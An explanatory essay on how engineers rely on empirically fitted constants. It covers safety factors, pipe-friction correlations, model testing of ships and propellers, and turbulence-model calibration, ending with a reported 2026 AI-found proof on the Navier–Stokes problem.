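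The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has lowered the factor in its code over a much longer period. The first edition, from 1914, required boilers to have a factor of 5 against the breaking strength of the steel. During the Second World War, engineers accepted 4 for pressure vessels to save steel, and the lower value became permanent in about 1950. ASME reduced it to 3.5 in 1999, which is still the value for ordinary vessels. Where the factor sets the thickness of a thin wall, lowering it from 5 to 3.5 saves 30 percent of the metal.

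Designers can use a lower factor of safety if they accept stricter rules on analysis, materials and inspection. An alternative set of ASME rules allowed a factor of 3 from 1968 and 2.4 from 2007. A vessel with a factor of 2.4 is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 3.5, because its makers have to know more about it.

### What survivors can prove

In much of this history, engineers begin with a generous factor, see the structures survive, and reduce it. Petroski gives several reasons: spare strength adds expense and weight, a familiar design seems to need less caution, and better materials and theory justify a smaller margin. After a collapse, they raise it again, at least for a while. Stephenson, whose factors for bridges like the Dee had been below 2, designed his next major bridge, the Britannia in Wales, far more cautiously.

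Surviving structures are useful evidence, but it takes a great many of them to show that a design has a low failure rate. If each of 36 bridges of one type had an 8 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them would stand is 0.92³⁶, or about 5 percent. So 36 survivors make a failure rate above 8 percent unlikely, but they can't rule out 5 percent, which would be an appalling rate for railway bridges. To make a rate above one in a thousand equally unlikely, engineers would need about 3,000 survivors. Stephenson estimated that Britain had built at least 25,000 railway bridges by 1856, but only dozens were of the Dee type.

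This arithmetic also assumes that the next bridge resembles the earlier ones and carries the same traffic. The Dee Bridge was longer than its predecessors, and the railway then changed the load on it.

Engineers cannot tell from a perfect safety record how much of the margin was necessary. A bridge with a factor of safety of 6 that never carries more than its expected load would also have survived with a factor of 3. The aircraft engineers of the 1920s had better evidence because they had instruments on board. When Doolittle landed safely after the load on his aircraft had reached 7.8 times its weight, they knew that it could take at least that much. They still did not know how much more it could take, or whether the next aircraft off the production line was equally strong.

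Stephenson had the same difficulty with the Britannia Bridge. He ran the railway inside wrought-iron tubes and built the towers tall enough to hold chains that would help support the tubes. The tubes proved strong enough on their own, so he left out the chains, and the towers' extra height went unused.

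## How does a measured coefficient replace a missing solution?

The engineer who chose the pump for the roof tank used her friction coefficient of 0.02 in the Darcy–Weisbach formula, which dates from the nineteenth century:

head loss = *f* (*L*/*D*) *V*²/(2*g*)

The head loss is the extra height of water the pump must supply to overcome friction. *L* is the length of the pipe, *D* its inside diameter, *V* the average speed of the water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *f* the friction coefficient, or friction factor. On its own the formula does little more than define *f*, because some value of *f* will fit any measured head loss. It becomes useful when an engineer can find *f* before the pipe is built.

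For slow, smooth flow, engineers can calculate *f* from theory. The equations of motion give a head loss of 32ν*LV*/(*gD*²), where ν is the kinematic viscosity. Setting this equal to the Darcy–Weisbach formula gives *f* = 64ν/(*VD*), which is 64 divided by the Reynolds number (Re). For turbulent flow, engineers have to determine *f* from tests.

Some engineers use a different coefficient, the Fanning friction factor. According to Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia, the usual chart gives values four times as large, so an engineer who confuses the two miscalculates head loss by a factor of four.

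### Two numbers instead of five

The pressure lost in each metre of pipe depends on the water's speed, density and viscosity, the diameter of the pipe, and the height of the bumps on its wall, ε. Testing ten values of each in every combination would take 100,000 tests.

Dimensional analysis reduces the number of tests. A physical law cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or metres, so it can be written using ratios whose units cancel. The six quantities here, counting the pressure loss, involve three basic units (mass, length and time), so by a standard theorem three independent ratios are enough. A convenient set is *f*, the Reynolds number and the relative roughness ε/*D*. So *f* depends on only two numbers, and covering every combination of ten values of each takes 100 tests.

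By the same argument, tests on one fluid are valid for another. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds reported that the character of a flow depends on the fluid's properties and on the product of its speed and the size of the space it occupies. Air has about 15 times the kinematic viscosity of water, so air at 30 metres per second has the same Reynolds number as water at 2 metres per second in the same pipe, and the same *f*. Experimenters at Britain's National Physical Laboratory later ran both fluids through smooth brass pipes, and the results fell along a single curve. *Friction Factors for Large Conduits Flowing Full* (Bradley and Thompson, 1951), a manual for the US Bureau of Reclamation, defends testing models of water machinery with air, although at high speeds engineers have to allow for changes in the air's density.

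Dimensional analysis cannot determine the curve itself. It also requires a complete list of variables, and the method does not reveal when an engineer has left one out.

### Sand and lacquer

In the 1850s the French engineer Henry Darcy tested 21 pipes of iron, lead and glass and found that the type of surface affected the flow. But the bumps in an ordinary pipe vary in size and spacing, so it is hard to compare how rough two pipes are. Johann Nikuradse, working under the physicist Ludwig Prandtl in Göttingen, made pipes whose roughness he could measure. He published the results in 1933, and they appeared in English as *Laws of Flow in Rough Pipes* (Nikuradse, 1950).

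He sifted building sand until the grains were nearly equal in size. For 0.8-millimetre grains, he used sieves with openings of 0.82 and 0.78 millimetres, then measured several hundred grains to check the average. He coated the inside of a brass pipe with thin lacquer, waited about half an hour until it was tacky, filled the pipe with sand and let the loose sand run out. In an early version, the lacquer washed away within days, which exposed more of each grain and raised the friction. The surface lasted only when he added a second coat and let each coat dry for three to four weeks.

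Nikuradse tested six relative roughnesses, with grains from about 1/15 to 1/507 of the pipe's radius, at Reynolds numbers from 600 to a million. At low Reynolds numbers the sand made no difference, even in some turbulent flows, because a thin layer of smooth flow along the wall covered the grains. As the Reynolds number rose, this layer became thinner, and the grains that stuck out of it created eddies and extra friction. Once all the grains stuck out, *f* stopped changing with the Reynolds number and depended only on the relative roughness:

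1/√*f* = 1.74 + 2 log₁₀(*r*/*k*)

Here *r* is the pipe's radius and *k* is the height of the grains. Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán had theoretical reasons for expecting a logarithm, but the constants came from the tests.

Commercial pipes behaved differently between the two extremes. In Nikuradse's pipes, *f* dropped and then rose again as the grains began to matter, while in commercial pipes it fell steadily. Cyril Colebrook and C. M. White tested pipes with sand of mixed sizes and found the reason: the largest grains disturb the smooth layer well before the small ones do, so the change is gradual. In 1939 Colebrook published a formula to cover the whole turbulent range:

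1/√*f* = −2 log₁₀[ε/(3.7*D*) + 2.51/(Re√*f*)]

If the pipe is perfectly smooth, the first term in the brackets vanishes and the formula becomes Prandtl's formula for smooth pipes. At very high Reynolds numbers the second term is negligible, which leaves Nikuradse's formula for rough pipes. Between these limits, Colebrook added the two terms because the sum fitted the tests, not because theory required it. Engineers therefore call his formula a correlation, an equation fitted to data and used to predict new cases within the range of those data.

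### A cast-iron water main

Suppose water flows at 2 metres per second through a new cast-iron pipe 0.3 metres across. The roughness table on Metzger & Willard's *Moody Diagram* gives cast iron a roughness of 0.00085 feet, or 0.26 millimetres. With a kinematic viscosity of one millionth of a square metre per second, the calculation starts with these numbers:

Re = 2 × 0.3 / 0.000001 = 600,000

ε/*D* = 0.26 / 300 = 0.00087

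Colebrook's formula has *f* on both sides, so the engineer guesses a value and repeats the calculation. A guess of 0.02 gives 0.0195 on the first round, and a second round leaves that figure unchanged. Over 100 metres, the head loss is:

0.0195 × (100 / 0.3) × 2² / (2 × 9.81) = 1.3 metres

The formula for smooth flow would give an *f* of 64 / 600,000, or about 0.00011, and a head loss of 7 millimetres. Both values are too low by a factor of about 180. The theory behind the formula is correct, but the flow in this pipe is turbulent.

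Engineers have worked hard to avoid the repeated guesses needed to solve Colebrook's formula. Goudar and Sonnad (2022), in *Comparison of the iterative approximations of the Colebrook-White equation*, give a direct formula that matches Colebrook's to within about a ten-billionth of a percent. Colebrook's formula itself matches real pipes much less closely.

Lewis Moody, a Princeton engineer, turned Colebrook's formula into the chart that engineers still use. His *Friction Factors for Pipe Flow* (1944) gave much wider margins of error. He expected *f* to be accurate to within about 5 percent for smooth tubing and 10 percent for commercial steel. For rough pipes he thought the error could be at least 10 percent, because nobody could measure roughness mechanically.

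The roughness of 0.26 millimetres is therefore itself an empirical constant, not a measured height. Someone tested a cast-iron pipe, found its *f*, and calculated the size of sand grain that would give the same friction. The roughness is more useful than a table of *f* values because it stays the same when the speed, the fluid or the diameter changes. It also does not have to be very accurate. If the real roughness of the main is 0.52 millimetres, twice the table value, *f* rises by 17 percent, from 0.0195 to 0.0229.

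Moody's chart applies only to new, clean pipes. Bradley and Thompson report that a thin film of algae with sand lodged in it cut the flow in the San Diego Aqueduct by 10 percent in summer. If the available head was the same, *f* must have risen by about 23 percent, since the flow varies as 1/√*f*. Rust can do more harm by narrowing the pipe. For a given flow and *f*, the head loss varies as 1/*D*⁵, so a crust that reduces the diameter from 300 millimetres to 280 raises the loss by 41 percent. However, some 34-year-old steel pipes had about the same friction as new ones because their owners had maintained them.

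Bradley and Thompson also found signs that the standard coefficients for bends contained an unstated safety margin. When they subtracted the usual allowance for bends from the losses measured in tests on large pipes, the friction left for the straight parts was often less than that of a perfectly smooth pipe. They concluded that engineers were overestimating bend losses in large pipes by 50 to 100 percent.

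### Manning's *n*

For rivers and canals, engineers usually use a formula named after the Irish engineer Robert Manning:

*V* = *R*^(2/3) *S*^(1/2) / *n*

*S* is the head loss per metre, and *R* is the area of the flow divided by the length of wall it touches, which for a full pipe is a quarter of the diameter. The coefficient *n* accounts for everything else. Unlike *f*, it has units (seconds divided by the cube root of a metre). Engineers who work in feet add a factor of 1.49 to the formula so that they can use the same tables of *n*.

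An engineer chooses *n* from a table of materials or by comparing a channel with photographs of others whose *n* somebody has measured. Common tables give coated cast iron a value between 0.010 and 0.014, with 0.013 as normal. For the water main above, these give:

| Value of *n* | Head loss per 100 m |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.3 m |
| 0.013 | 2.1 m |
| 0.014 | 2.5 m |

The lowest value agrees with Colebrook's formula, and the normal one gives a loss about 60 percent higher. Part of the difference is probably an allowance for older pipes, but the table does not separate it from the friction. *Hydraulic Friction Factors for Pipe Flow* warns that different formulas can give significantly different losses when engineers pick one coefficient by material alone, and that even minor differences may accumulate in a complex pipe network.

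Hydrologists commonly put the error in a trained engineer's choice of *n* for a natural channel at about 15 percent. Because the head loss varies as *n*², an *n* that is 15 percent too high makes the calculated loss 32 percent too high. Moody's 10 percent applies to the loss itself, but his pipes were new, round and factory-made, so the comparison favors his method.

Manning's formula leaves out viscosity, so it would give the same answer for heavy oil as for water. It works for rivers because viscosity has almost no effect on turbulent flow in large, rough channels. Some engineers preferred it for large pipes too. *The laws of flow in rough pipes* (Williamson, 1951) rechecked Nikuradse's data, compared Nikuradse's formula with experience of large concrete pipes, and concluded that engineers should discard it in favour of formulas like Manning's.

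The two sides could disagree for so long partly because their formulas give similar answers. If relative roughness rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, Nikuradse's formula multiplies *f* by 1.93. In a formula of Manning's type, *f* varies as the cube root of relative roughness, so the same rise multiplies it by 2.15. The two results differ by about 12 percent, which an error in judging the roughness could easily hide.

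### Later tests of the smooth-pipe curve

Prandtl's formula for smooth pipes is one limit of Colebrook's. The constants in Prandtl's formula came from Nikuradse's tests at Reynolds numbers up to 3.2 million. Much later, engineers at Princeton built the Superpipe, which uses highly compressed air to reach 35 million. Compressing the air makes it denser, which lowers its kinematic viscosity.

*Mean-flow scaling of turbulent pipe flow* (1998) reported friction more than 5 percent above Prandtl's formula at high Reynolds numbers. The experimenters later improved their corrections for errors in the pressure readings, which lowered the friction by up to 1.6 percent. With the new corrections, McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005), in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, found that Prandtl's formula was 2 percent off at a Reynolds number of 1.8 million and 3 percent off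 at 4 million. The first of these is within the range that Nikuradse had tested. They fitted new constants:

Prandtl: 1/√*f* = 2.0 log₁₀(Re√*f*) − 0.8

Superpipe: 1/√*f* = 1.930 log₁₀(Re√*f*) − 0.537

Furuichi and Terao later ran water through a pipe in Japan at Reynolds numbers up to 17.7 million (*Friction factor for high Reynolds number*, 2013). They measured less friction than Prandtl's formula predicts, whereas earlier tests had shown more.

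Computer simulations of the individual eddies have not settled the matter. *Direct numerical simulation of turbulent pipe flow up to Re_τ ≈ 5200* (Yao, Rezaeiravesh and colleagues, 2022) reached a Reynolds number of 240,000 with a grid of roughly 64 billion points, and found friction 0.6 percent below Prandtl's formula. *One-point statistics for turbulent pipe flow up to Re_τ ≈ 6000* (2021) put it about 2 percent below. Both results are closer to the Japanese tests than to the Superpipe, but neither simulation comes near the Reynolds numbers where the experiments differ most. Even the flow in the cast-iron main, at a Reynolds number of 600,000, is beyond the range of the 2022 simulation, which also assumed a perfectly smooth pipe.

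Researchers are still fitting formulas to the old data. *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a computer search for new formulas that fit both Nikuradse's tests and the Superpipe's. The dispute matters little to someone choosing a pump. A 3 percent error in *f* changes the 18.3 metres required for the roof tank by only 10 centimetres.

### Froude's ships

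An engineer can test a small pipe and apply the result to a large one by matching two numbers. Scaling up from a model ship is harder, because a ship loses energy both to friction along the hull and to the waves it makes. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, while the waves depend on the ship's speed divided by the square root of its length, and no practical model can match both quantities at once.

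If a ship 100 metres long travels at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model has to travel at 10/√25, or 2 metres per second, to make waves of the same pattern. To match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second.

In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude worked around this problem by treating friction and wave resistance separately. He measured friction by towing flat planks up to 50 feet long. For a new ship, he towed a model at the speed that made its waves proportional to the ship's, subtracted the friction of a plank with the model's length and wetted area, and treated the remainder as wave resistance. He then scaled up the wave resistance and added the friction of a plank as long as the ship.

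Modern engineers do much the same with dimensionless coefficients, which they get by dividing the resistance by ½ρ*AV*² (ρ is the water's density and *A* the hull's wetted area). Since 1957 many have used a standard formula for the friction part:

*C* = 0.075 / (log₁₀Re − 2)²

The Reynolds number is 8 million for the model and a billion for the ship. If the model's total coefficient is 0.00450, the calculation runs as follows:

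| Part of the resistance | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, from the formula | 0.00312 | 0.00153 |
| Remainder, assumed equal | 0.00138 | 0.00138 |
| Correlation allowance | none | 0.00040 |
| Total | 0.00450 | 0.00331 |

An engineer who skipped the split and applied the model's total to the ship would overestimate its resistance by 36 percent.

The correlation allowance is another empirical constant. Towing tanks find it by comparing their past predictions with the measured performance of finished ships. American tanks traditionally used 0.0004 for a new hull. The allowance covers the roughness of the real hull and any errors in the method, such as the assumption that a curved hull has the friction of a flat plank. Some tanks have used negative allowances for very long ships, which roughness alone could not explain. An allowance found in one tank with one friction formula may therefore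 be wrong for another tank or formula.

### Durand and Lesley's propellers

Aircraft designers in 1916 could not separate the effects of a propeller's features as neatly as Froude had isolated friction by towing a plank, because the theories of the time did not predict thrust and efficiency accurately enough for design. William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University spent about ten years measuring thrust and efficiency instead, as the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti recounts in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

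Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers, each three feet across. The propellers covered every combination of three pitch ratios and two versions each of the blade's width, its outline, its cross-section and the way its pitch varied along its length. The pitch ratio is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn through a solid, divided by its diameter. For any feature, a designer could compare two propellers that differed only in that feature and see what the change did. Durand and Lesley could measure the effect of a wider blade without knowing why it occurred.

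They plotted the results against the advance ratio, *V*/(*nD*), where *V* is the speed of the aircraft and *n* is now the number of turns per second. A 2.7-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 45 metres per second has an advance ratio of 0.67. A 0.9-metre model that turns 37.5 times a second in a wind of 22.5 metres per second has the same ratio. So a designer could read a full-size propeller's efficiency from a model's curve. When Durand and Lesley compared model results with those of full-size propellers in flight in the 1920s, they differed by up to about 10 percent, which was accurate enough for choosing between designs.

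An engineer can use a coefficient from a test in a new job if every ratio that affects it has the same value in both, or at least lies within the tested range. The propeller charts met this condition only while the blades were fairly slow. In the example above, the advance ratios match, but the tips of the full-size propeller rotate at 212 metres per second and those of the model at 106. This difference matters little when both speeds are well below the speed of sound, which is about 340 metres per second. As engines became more powerful, the tips of some propellers came close to that speed, and those propellers became much less efficient. Engineers then had to add the ratio of tip speed to the speed of sound as a variable and test again.

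## How do turbulence models use fitted constants, and where do they go wrong?

Durand and Lesley's charts gave the thrust of a whole propeller, but not the pressure at a particular point on a blade. Engineers who need that detail, for a wing flap or the inside of a valve, usually divide the flow into small cells and solve the equations of motion across them by computer. Following every eddy would take too long, so they solve for the average flow, which requires constants fitted to measurements.

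### The closure problem

At any point in a turbulent flow, the velocity is an average plus a fluctuation. For flow over a flat plate, call the velocity along the plate *u* = *U* + *u*′ and the velocity away from it *v* = *V* + *v*′, where the capitals are averages. The fluctuations average to zero by definition. Many terms in the Navier–Stokes equations contain the velocity only once, so averaging them simply replaces *u* with *U*. But a moving fluid carries its own momentum, so the equations also contain products of velocities. With angle brackets for averages:

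⟨*uv*⟩ = *UV* + ⟨*u*′*v*′⟩

Suppose that for half the time the air at one point moves along the plate at 12 metres per second and towards it at 1, and for the other half it moves along at 8 and away at 1. The averages are 10 and 0, so *UV* is zero, but the average of *uv* is (12 × −1 + 8 × 1)/2, or −2. Fast air moves towards the plate and slow air moves away, so momentum moves towards the plate even though, on average, no air does. Multiplying by the density of air, 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, gives a stress of 2.4 newtons per square metre between the layers. Engineers call such terms Reynolds stresses, after Osborne Reynolds, who derived them in 1895.

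In three dimensions, the four averaged equations (three for momentum and one for mass) have ten unknowns: three velocities, the pressure and six Reynolds stresses. Exact equations for the stresses exist, but they contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, which add ten more unknowns, as well as terms that involve the pressure. The equations for these triple products contain products of four. Averaging always leaves more unknowns than equations, which is called the closure problem, so modellers have to assume a relation.

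### An eddy viscosity and five constants

Most engineers use an assumption that the French physicist Joseph Boussinesq proposed in 1877. In smooth flow, the friction between two layers is proportional to how quickly the velocity changes from one to the next. Boussinesq treated the eddies as if they produced friction in the same way:

−⟨*u*′*v*′⟩ = *ν*ₜ d*U*/d*y*

Here *y* is the distance from the wall and *ν*ₜ is the eddy viscosity. If the velocity in the example changes by 100 metres per second for each metre of height, *ν*ₜ is 2/100, or 0.02 square metres per second, over a thousand times the ordinary kinematic viscosity of air. The comparison with ordinary friction is loose, because molecules travel a tiny distance between collisions, while the largest eddies can be as big as the layer they stir. *ν*ₜ is also a property of the flow rather than the fluid, so it varies from place to place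 and the engineer still has to find it.

The *k*–*ε* model, which researchers at Imperial College London developed in the early 1970s, finds it from two quantities. The first, *k*, is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per kilogram of fluid, and *ε* is the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat. The only combination of the two with the units of viscosity is *k*²/*ε*, so the model sets:

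*ν*ₜ = *C*μ *k*²/*ε*

It then needs an equation for each:

rate of change of *k* = *P* − *ε* + spreading

rate of change of *ε* = (*ε*/*k*)(*C*₁*P* − *C*₂*ε*) + spreading

*P* is the rate at which the average flow transfers energy to the eddies, and the model sets it equal to *ν*ₜ(d*U*/d*y*)². Eddies also spread *k* and *ε* sideways, at rates proportional to *ν*ₜ/*σ*ₖ and *ν*ₜ/*σ*ε. The first equation is an energy budget. An exact equation for *ε* also exists, but nobody could measure many of its terms, so the modellers wrote a simpler one with a similar form to the first.

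The standard constants are *C*μ = 0.09, *C*₁ = 1.44, *C*₂ = 1.92, *σ*ₖ = 1.0 and *σ*ε = 1.3. Setting *σ*ₖ to 1.0 means assuming that eddies spread energy as readily as momentum. The modellers chose most of the others using flows so simple that all but one or two terms drop out of the equations.

### Three simple flows

In many shear layers, where fast fluid slides past slow fluid, the eddies lose energy about as quickly as they gain it, so *P* = *ε*. Combining this with the two formulas for *ν*ₜ gives:

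*C*μ = (⟨*u*′*v*′⟩/*k*)²

Measurements put that stress at about 0.3 times *k*, and 0.3² is 0.09.

Behind a grid in a wind tunnel, the average velocity is the same everywhere. Nothing feeds the eddies, so *P* is zero and they die away. The two equations then predict that *k* falls as time to the power −*n*, with:

*C*₂ = (*n* + 1)/*n*

A *C*₂ of 1.92 corresponds to an *n* of 1.09. Most experiments show a faster decay, with *n* between about 1.1 and 1.4, and an *n* of 1.3 would give a *C*₂ of 1.77. The standard value is therefore at the edge of the range measured in its own test case, presumably because it suited other flows better.

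The third flow is the layer near a wall where the average velocity rises with the logarithm of distance:

*U*/*u*\* = (1/*κ*) ln(*yu*\*/*ν*) + *B*

The friction velocity, *u*\*, is the square root of the wall's friction stress divided by the fluid's density, *ν* is the ordinary kinematic viscosity, and *B* is about 5 for a smooth wall. The von Kármán constant, *κ*, sets the slope. Engineers call this formula the law of the wall. Putting it into the equation for *ε* leaves a single condition:

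*κ*² = *σ*ε √*C*μ (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

The standard constants give a *κ*² of 1.3 × 0.3 × 0.48, or 0.187, so *κ* is 0.43. Measured values are close to 0.4. This shows that the constants agree with one another, but it is not an independent test, because modellers used the same layer to choose *C*₁ and *σ*ε. A *C*₁ of 1.49 would give a *κ* of 0.41.

A better test is a flow with a steady velocity gradient and no walls. The model predicts that *P*/*ε* in this flow settles at (*C*₂ − 1)/(*C*₁ − 1), or 2.1, but experiments give about 1.7.

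### The dispute over the von Kármán constant

Engineers long took *κ* to be 0.40 or 0.41 in every flow along a smooth wall. In the formulas for pipe friction, the coefficient of the logarithm equals 2.303/(*κ*√8), so Prandtl's coefficient of 2.0 implies a *κ* of 0.41, and the Superpipe's 1.930 implies 0.42. A large simulation of flow between two flat plates, which Myoungkyu Lee and Robert Moser published in 2015, gave 0.384, and several sets of measurements on single flat plates gave similar values.

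Some researchers conclude that *κ* depends on the type of flow. Others blame the data, because the logarithm fits only part of the layer and the fitted value of *κ* depends on which part they use. *A Library for Wall-Modelled Large-Eddy Simulation Based on OpenFOAM Technology* (2018) puts the lower limit at a *yu*\*/*ν* of about 30 and the upper limit at about 0.3 of the layer's thickness. Researchers who start the fit at a *yu*\*/*ν* of several hundred can get a different slope from the same measurements.

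The difference in *κ* matters most when an engineer extrapolates from a wind tunnel to a full-size aircraft. Suppose two models agree at a point where *U*/*u*\* is 22, and the engineer extends the logarithmic law to a *yu*\*/*ν* a hundred times greater. *U*/*u*\* rises to 33.2 with a *κ* of 0.41 and to 34.0 with a *κ* of 0.384. At a given speed, friction varies as the inverse square of *U*/*u*\*, so the second model predicts about 4 percent less friction.

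### Round jets and plane jets

A jet of air widens as it mixes with the air around it. The table shows how much its half-width (the distance from the centre to where the speed is half that at the centre) grows for each metre it travels.

| Jet | Measured | Standard *k*–*ε* |
|---|---|---|
| Plane, from a long slot | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Round, from a circular hole | 0.086 to 0.096 | 0.12 |

The model predicts the spreading rate of a plane jet correctly but overestimates that of a round jet by 25 to 40 percent. It also predicts that round jets spread faster than plane ones, when they actually spread more slowly.

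An engineer who cares only about round jets can raise *C*₁ from 1.44 to about 1.60. The model then destroys turbulent energy faster, the eddy viscosity falls and the jet narrows. But plane jets now spread too slowly. The condition for the wall layer also gives a *κ* of 0.35, which makes the velocity profile near a wall 22 percent steeper.

She could restore *κ* by raising *σ*ε from 1.3 to 1.95. This causes trouble at the outer edge of the jet, where turbulent air meets still air. The aerodynamicist Philippe Spalart (2023), in *An Old-Fashioned Framework for Machine Learning in Turbulence Modeling*, stresses that a model has to behave well at this edge, and that fairly simple mathematics shows whether it does. In the *k*–*ε* model, the eddy viscosity falls to zero in a straight line there, while *k* falls as a power of the distance from the edge:

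power = *σ*ₖ/(2*σ*ₖ − *σ*ε)

The power is 1.4 with the standard constants and 20 with a *σ*ε of 1.95. At a *σ*ε of 2.0, this solution no longer exists. The correction for round jets has therefore made the model less accurate near walls, and correcting that has brought it close to failure at the edge of every jet. Each constant appears in several of these conditions, and five constants cannot satisfy them all exactly.

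### Rising pressure and separated flow

Over the rear of a wing, the air moves towards higher pressure, which slows it down. Engineers call this rise in pressure an adverse pressure gradient. If it is strong enough, the air next to the surface stops and reverses, the flow separates from the wing, and the wing loses lift.

The formula for *ν*ₜ overestimates the stress in such flows. It implies that the stress is 0.3 × √(*P*/*ε*) times *k*. If the eddies gain energy twice as fast as they lose it, the predicted ratio of stress to *k* is 0.42, but in real layers it stays near 0.3. The extra stress brings too much fast air down to the surface, so the computed flow stays attached when the real one would separate. Florian Menter's 1994 SST model, now one of the two most widely used in aerospace, limits the ratio to about 0.31.

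This can't be the whole explanation, because the *k*–*ω* model uses an equivalent formula for *ν*ₜ, with a different second quantity in place of *ε*, yet is more accurate when pressure rises along the flow. Spalart knows of no explanation from first principles for this advantage. He also says that repeated attempts to fix the *k*–*ε* model's low accuracy in these flows have failed, although many engineers still try the *k*–*ε* model first.

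The errors are easy to see once the flow has separated. Water or air flowing over a downward step separates at the corner and reattaches to the floor further along. In one widely used experiment, it reattached about 7 step heights downstream. Calculations with the standard *k*–*ε* model have typically put this point at 5 to 6 step heights, 15 to 30 percent too close to the step. A round cylinder across the wind sheds large vortices from alternate sides, and Spalart gives any model of the steady average flow very little chance of predicting the flow accurately.

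### Spalart's case for an empirical model

One response to these failures is to base the model more closely on the exact equations. Reynolds-stress models do this by solving a separate equation for each of the six stresses, plus one more. Spalart calls their accuracy a relative disappointment, because the extra equations introduce more unknown terms, each of which needs its own assumption.

In 1992, Spalart and Steven Allmaras wrote a single equation for the eddy viscosity itself, rather than starting with the energy of the eddies. It has terms that make the viscosity grow, spread and die away near a wall. They did not derive it from an exact equation. Spalart says that it rested on facts about turbulence "countable on the fingers of one hand", and he describes turbulence models in general as "surprisingly arbitrary". He thinks a simple model is more likely to work in flows its makers never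 considered, and easier for other people to understand and improve.

Simplicity matters because engineers use one model for a whole aircraft. An airliner coming in to land has long smooth layers of slowed air on its wings, wakes from the flaps, vortices, and reversed flow behind the landing gear. Tuning the model for one of these flows can make its predictions of the others worse.

Physical names for a model's quantities are also a poor reason to trust it. In the wall layer, the *k*–*ε* equations make *k* the same at every distance from the wall, but the real *k* varies with distance and with the Reynolds number. The calculation can still give a good eddy viscosity, and so a good average flow, because the errors in *k* and *ε* offset each other. Correcting only *k* to match measurements would make the prediction worse. Spalart suspects that all models of the usual types have this limitation,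 and he knows of no cure.

### Learned corrections

Detailed simulations now supply far more data than modellers had in the 1970s, so many researchers have tried to find better closures by machine learning. In August 2023, Spalart judged that neither NASA nor the makers of commercial software had adopted any model from this work. He wrote that many of the published models were unusable because they contained mathematical or physical errors or fitted a few flows too closely.

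He and a colleague tried a modest version of the exercise. They took simulations of flow in a flat channel and worked out the form one function in the Spalart–Allmaras model would need to reproduce them. The function, which depends on a single ratio, *r*, controls how fast the eddy viscosity dies away. The data covered values of *r* from 0.22 to 1 and were useful only from 0.4 to 0.85, but the function must be defined for every *r* from zero upwards. They also had to smooth the data, leave out the centre of the channel, and force the function to equal 1 at *r* = 1 to keep the law of the wall. They still did not have a new version to recommend. Somebody who knew the model well would have had to make the same decisions for a neural network.

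Research since then has taken up the point about the law of the wall. In the Spalart–Allmaras model, the coefficient for destruction near a wall, *c*w, depends on the one for growth, *c*b:

*c*w = *c*b/*κ*² + 2.43

With the standard *c*b of 0.1355 and a *κ* of 0.41, *c*w is 3.24. If a learning program raises *c*b by 20 percent to fit some flow but leaves *c*w unchanged, the model's *κ* becomes 0.45, and its predictions along any ordinary wall are wrong. Raising *c*w to 3.40 as well keeps *κ* at 0.41. *Constrained re-calibration of Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes models* (2023) pointed out that earlier learning methods did not necessarily keep such conditions, and built them into the fitting.

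In *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem*, Li, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested how much the condition matters in a channel with a row of smooth hills along its floor, where the flow separates behind each crest. For a Reynolds number of 5,600, they adjusted *c*b from point to point until the model reproduced accurate data. They then trained two versions of a neural network to predict the adjustment from local properties of the flow, one that left *c*w fixed and one that changed it along with *c*b.

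Both versions fitted the training case about equally well. They differed when the researchers applied them, without further fitting, at Reynolds numbers of 10,595, 19,000 and 37,000. The version with a fixed *c*w predicted an unrealistically short separated region, and its error grew with the Reynolds number. The version that kept the law of the wall had the smallest error in every test, and that error hardly changed from the lowest Reynolds number to the highest.

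This is progress on one of Spalart's complaints, since the correction worked at speeds outside the range its makers had fitted. But the hills all had the same shape, and industrial flows can have Reynolds numbers around a billion. Li and colleagues describe the result as "an existence proof rather than a universal closure". It doesn't yet give engineers a general model for new shapes.

Menter has taken a different approach with GEKO, a model in the commercial ANSYS software. Users can adjust it in six ways, for example to make separation come earlier or later, and none of the adjustments changes its predictions for a flat plate. A wind-turbine engineer and a car engineer can therefore choose different settings. Spalart dislikes this because he wants one model for all flows, but he had kept flat-plate predictions unchanged in the same way in unpublished versions of his own model.

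### Simulating the eddies instead

Engineers could avoid most of these constants by computing the eddies, as researchers do for pipes at modest Reynolds numbers. The amount of computation depends on how many of the eddies they resolve. Li and colleagues give formulas for how it grows with the Reynolds number.

| Method | Increase in cost |
|---|---|
| All eddies | about 810 times |
| All but the smallest eddies | about 520 times |
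| Large eddies, with a formula near walls | about 14 times |
| Average flow only | slight |

Only the last two are plausible for a whole aircraft, and the way of resolving eddies that takes less computation brings back an empirical constant, *κ*, because its formula near the wall is usually some version of the law of the wall. The formula is also an approximation because it applies a law for average velocities to a velocity that changes from moment to moment.

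In 2023 Spalart thought this method still took too much computing to use on a full wing, and reported that it had done poorly in recent tests on a smooth bump. He expected hybrids, which average the flow near the surface and compute the eddies beyond it, to remain in use for decades. Any simulation that follows eddies also has to run long enough for the averages to settle. The error falls only with the square root of the running time, so halving it takes four times as long. The remaining error makes it hard to tell whether a small change to a wing has improved it, so Spalart considered such simulations useful for analysing a design but not for optimising one.

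### The 2026 proofs

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI settled whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup or a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working together for 88 hours, found a proof that blowup can occur. Another of the company's models took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

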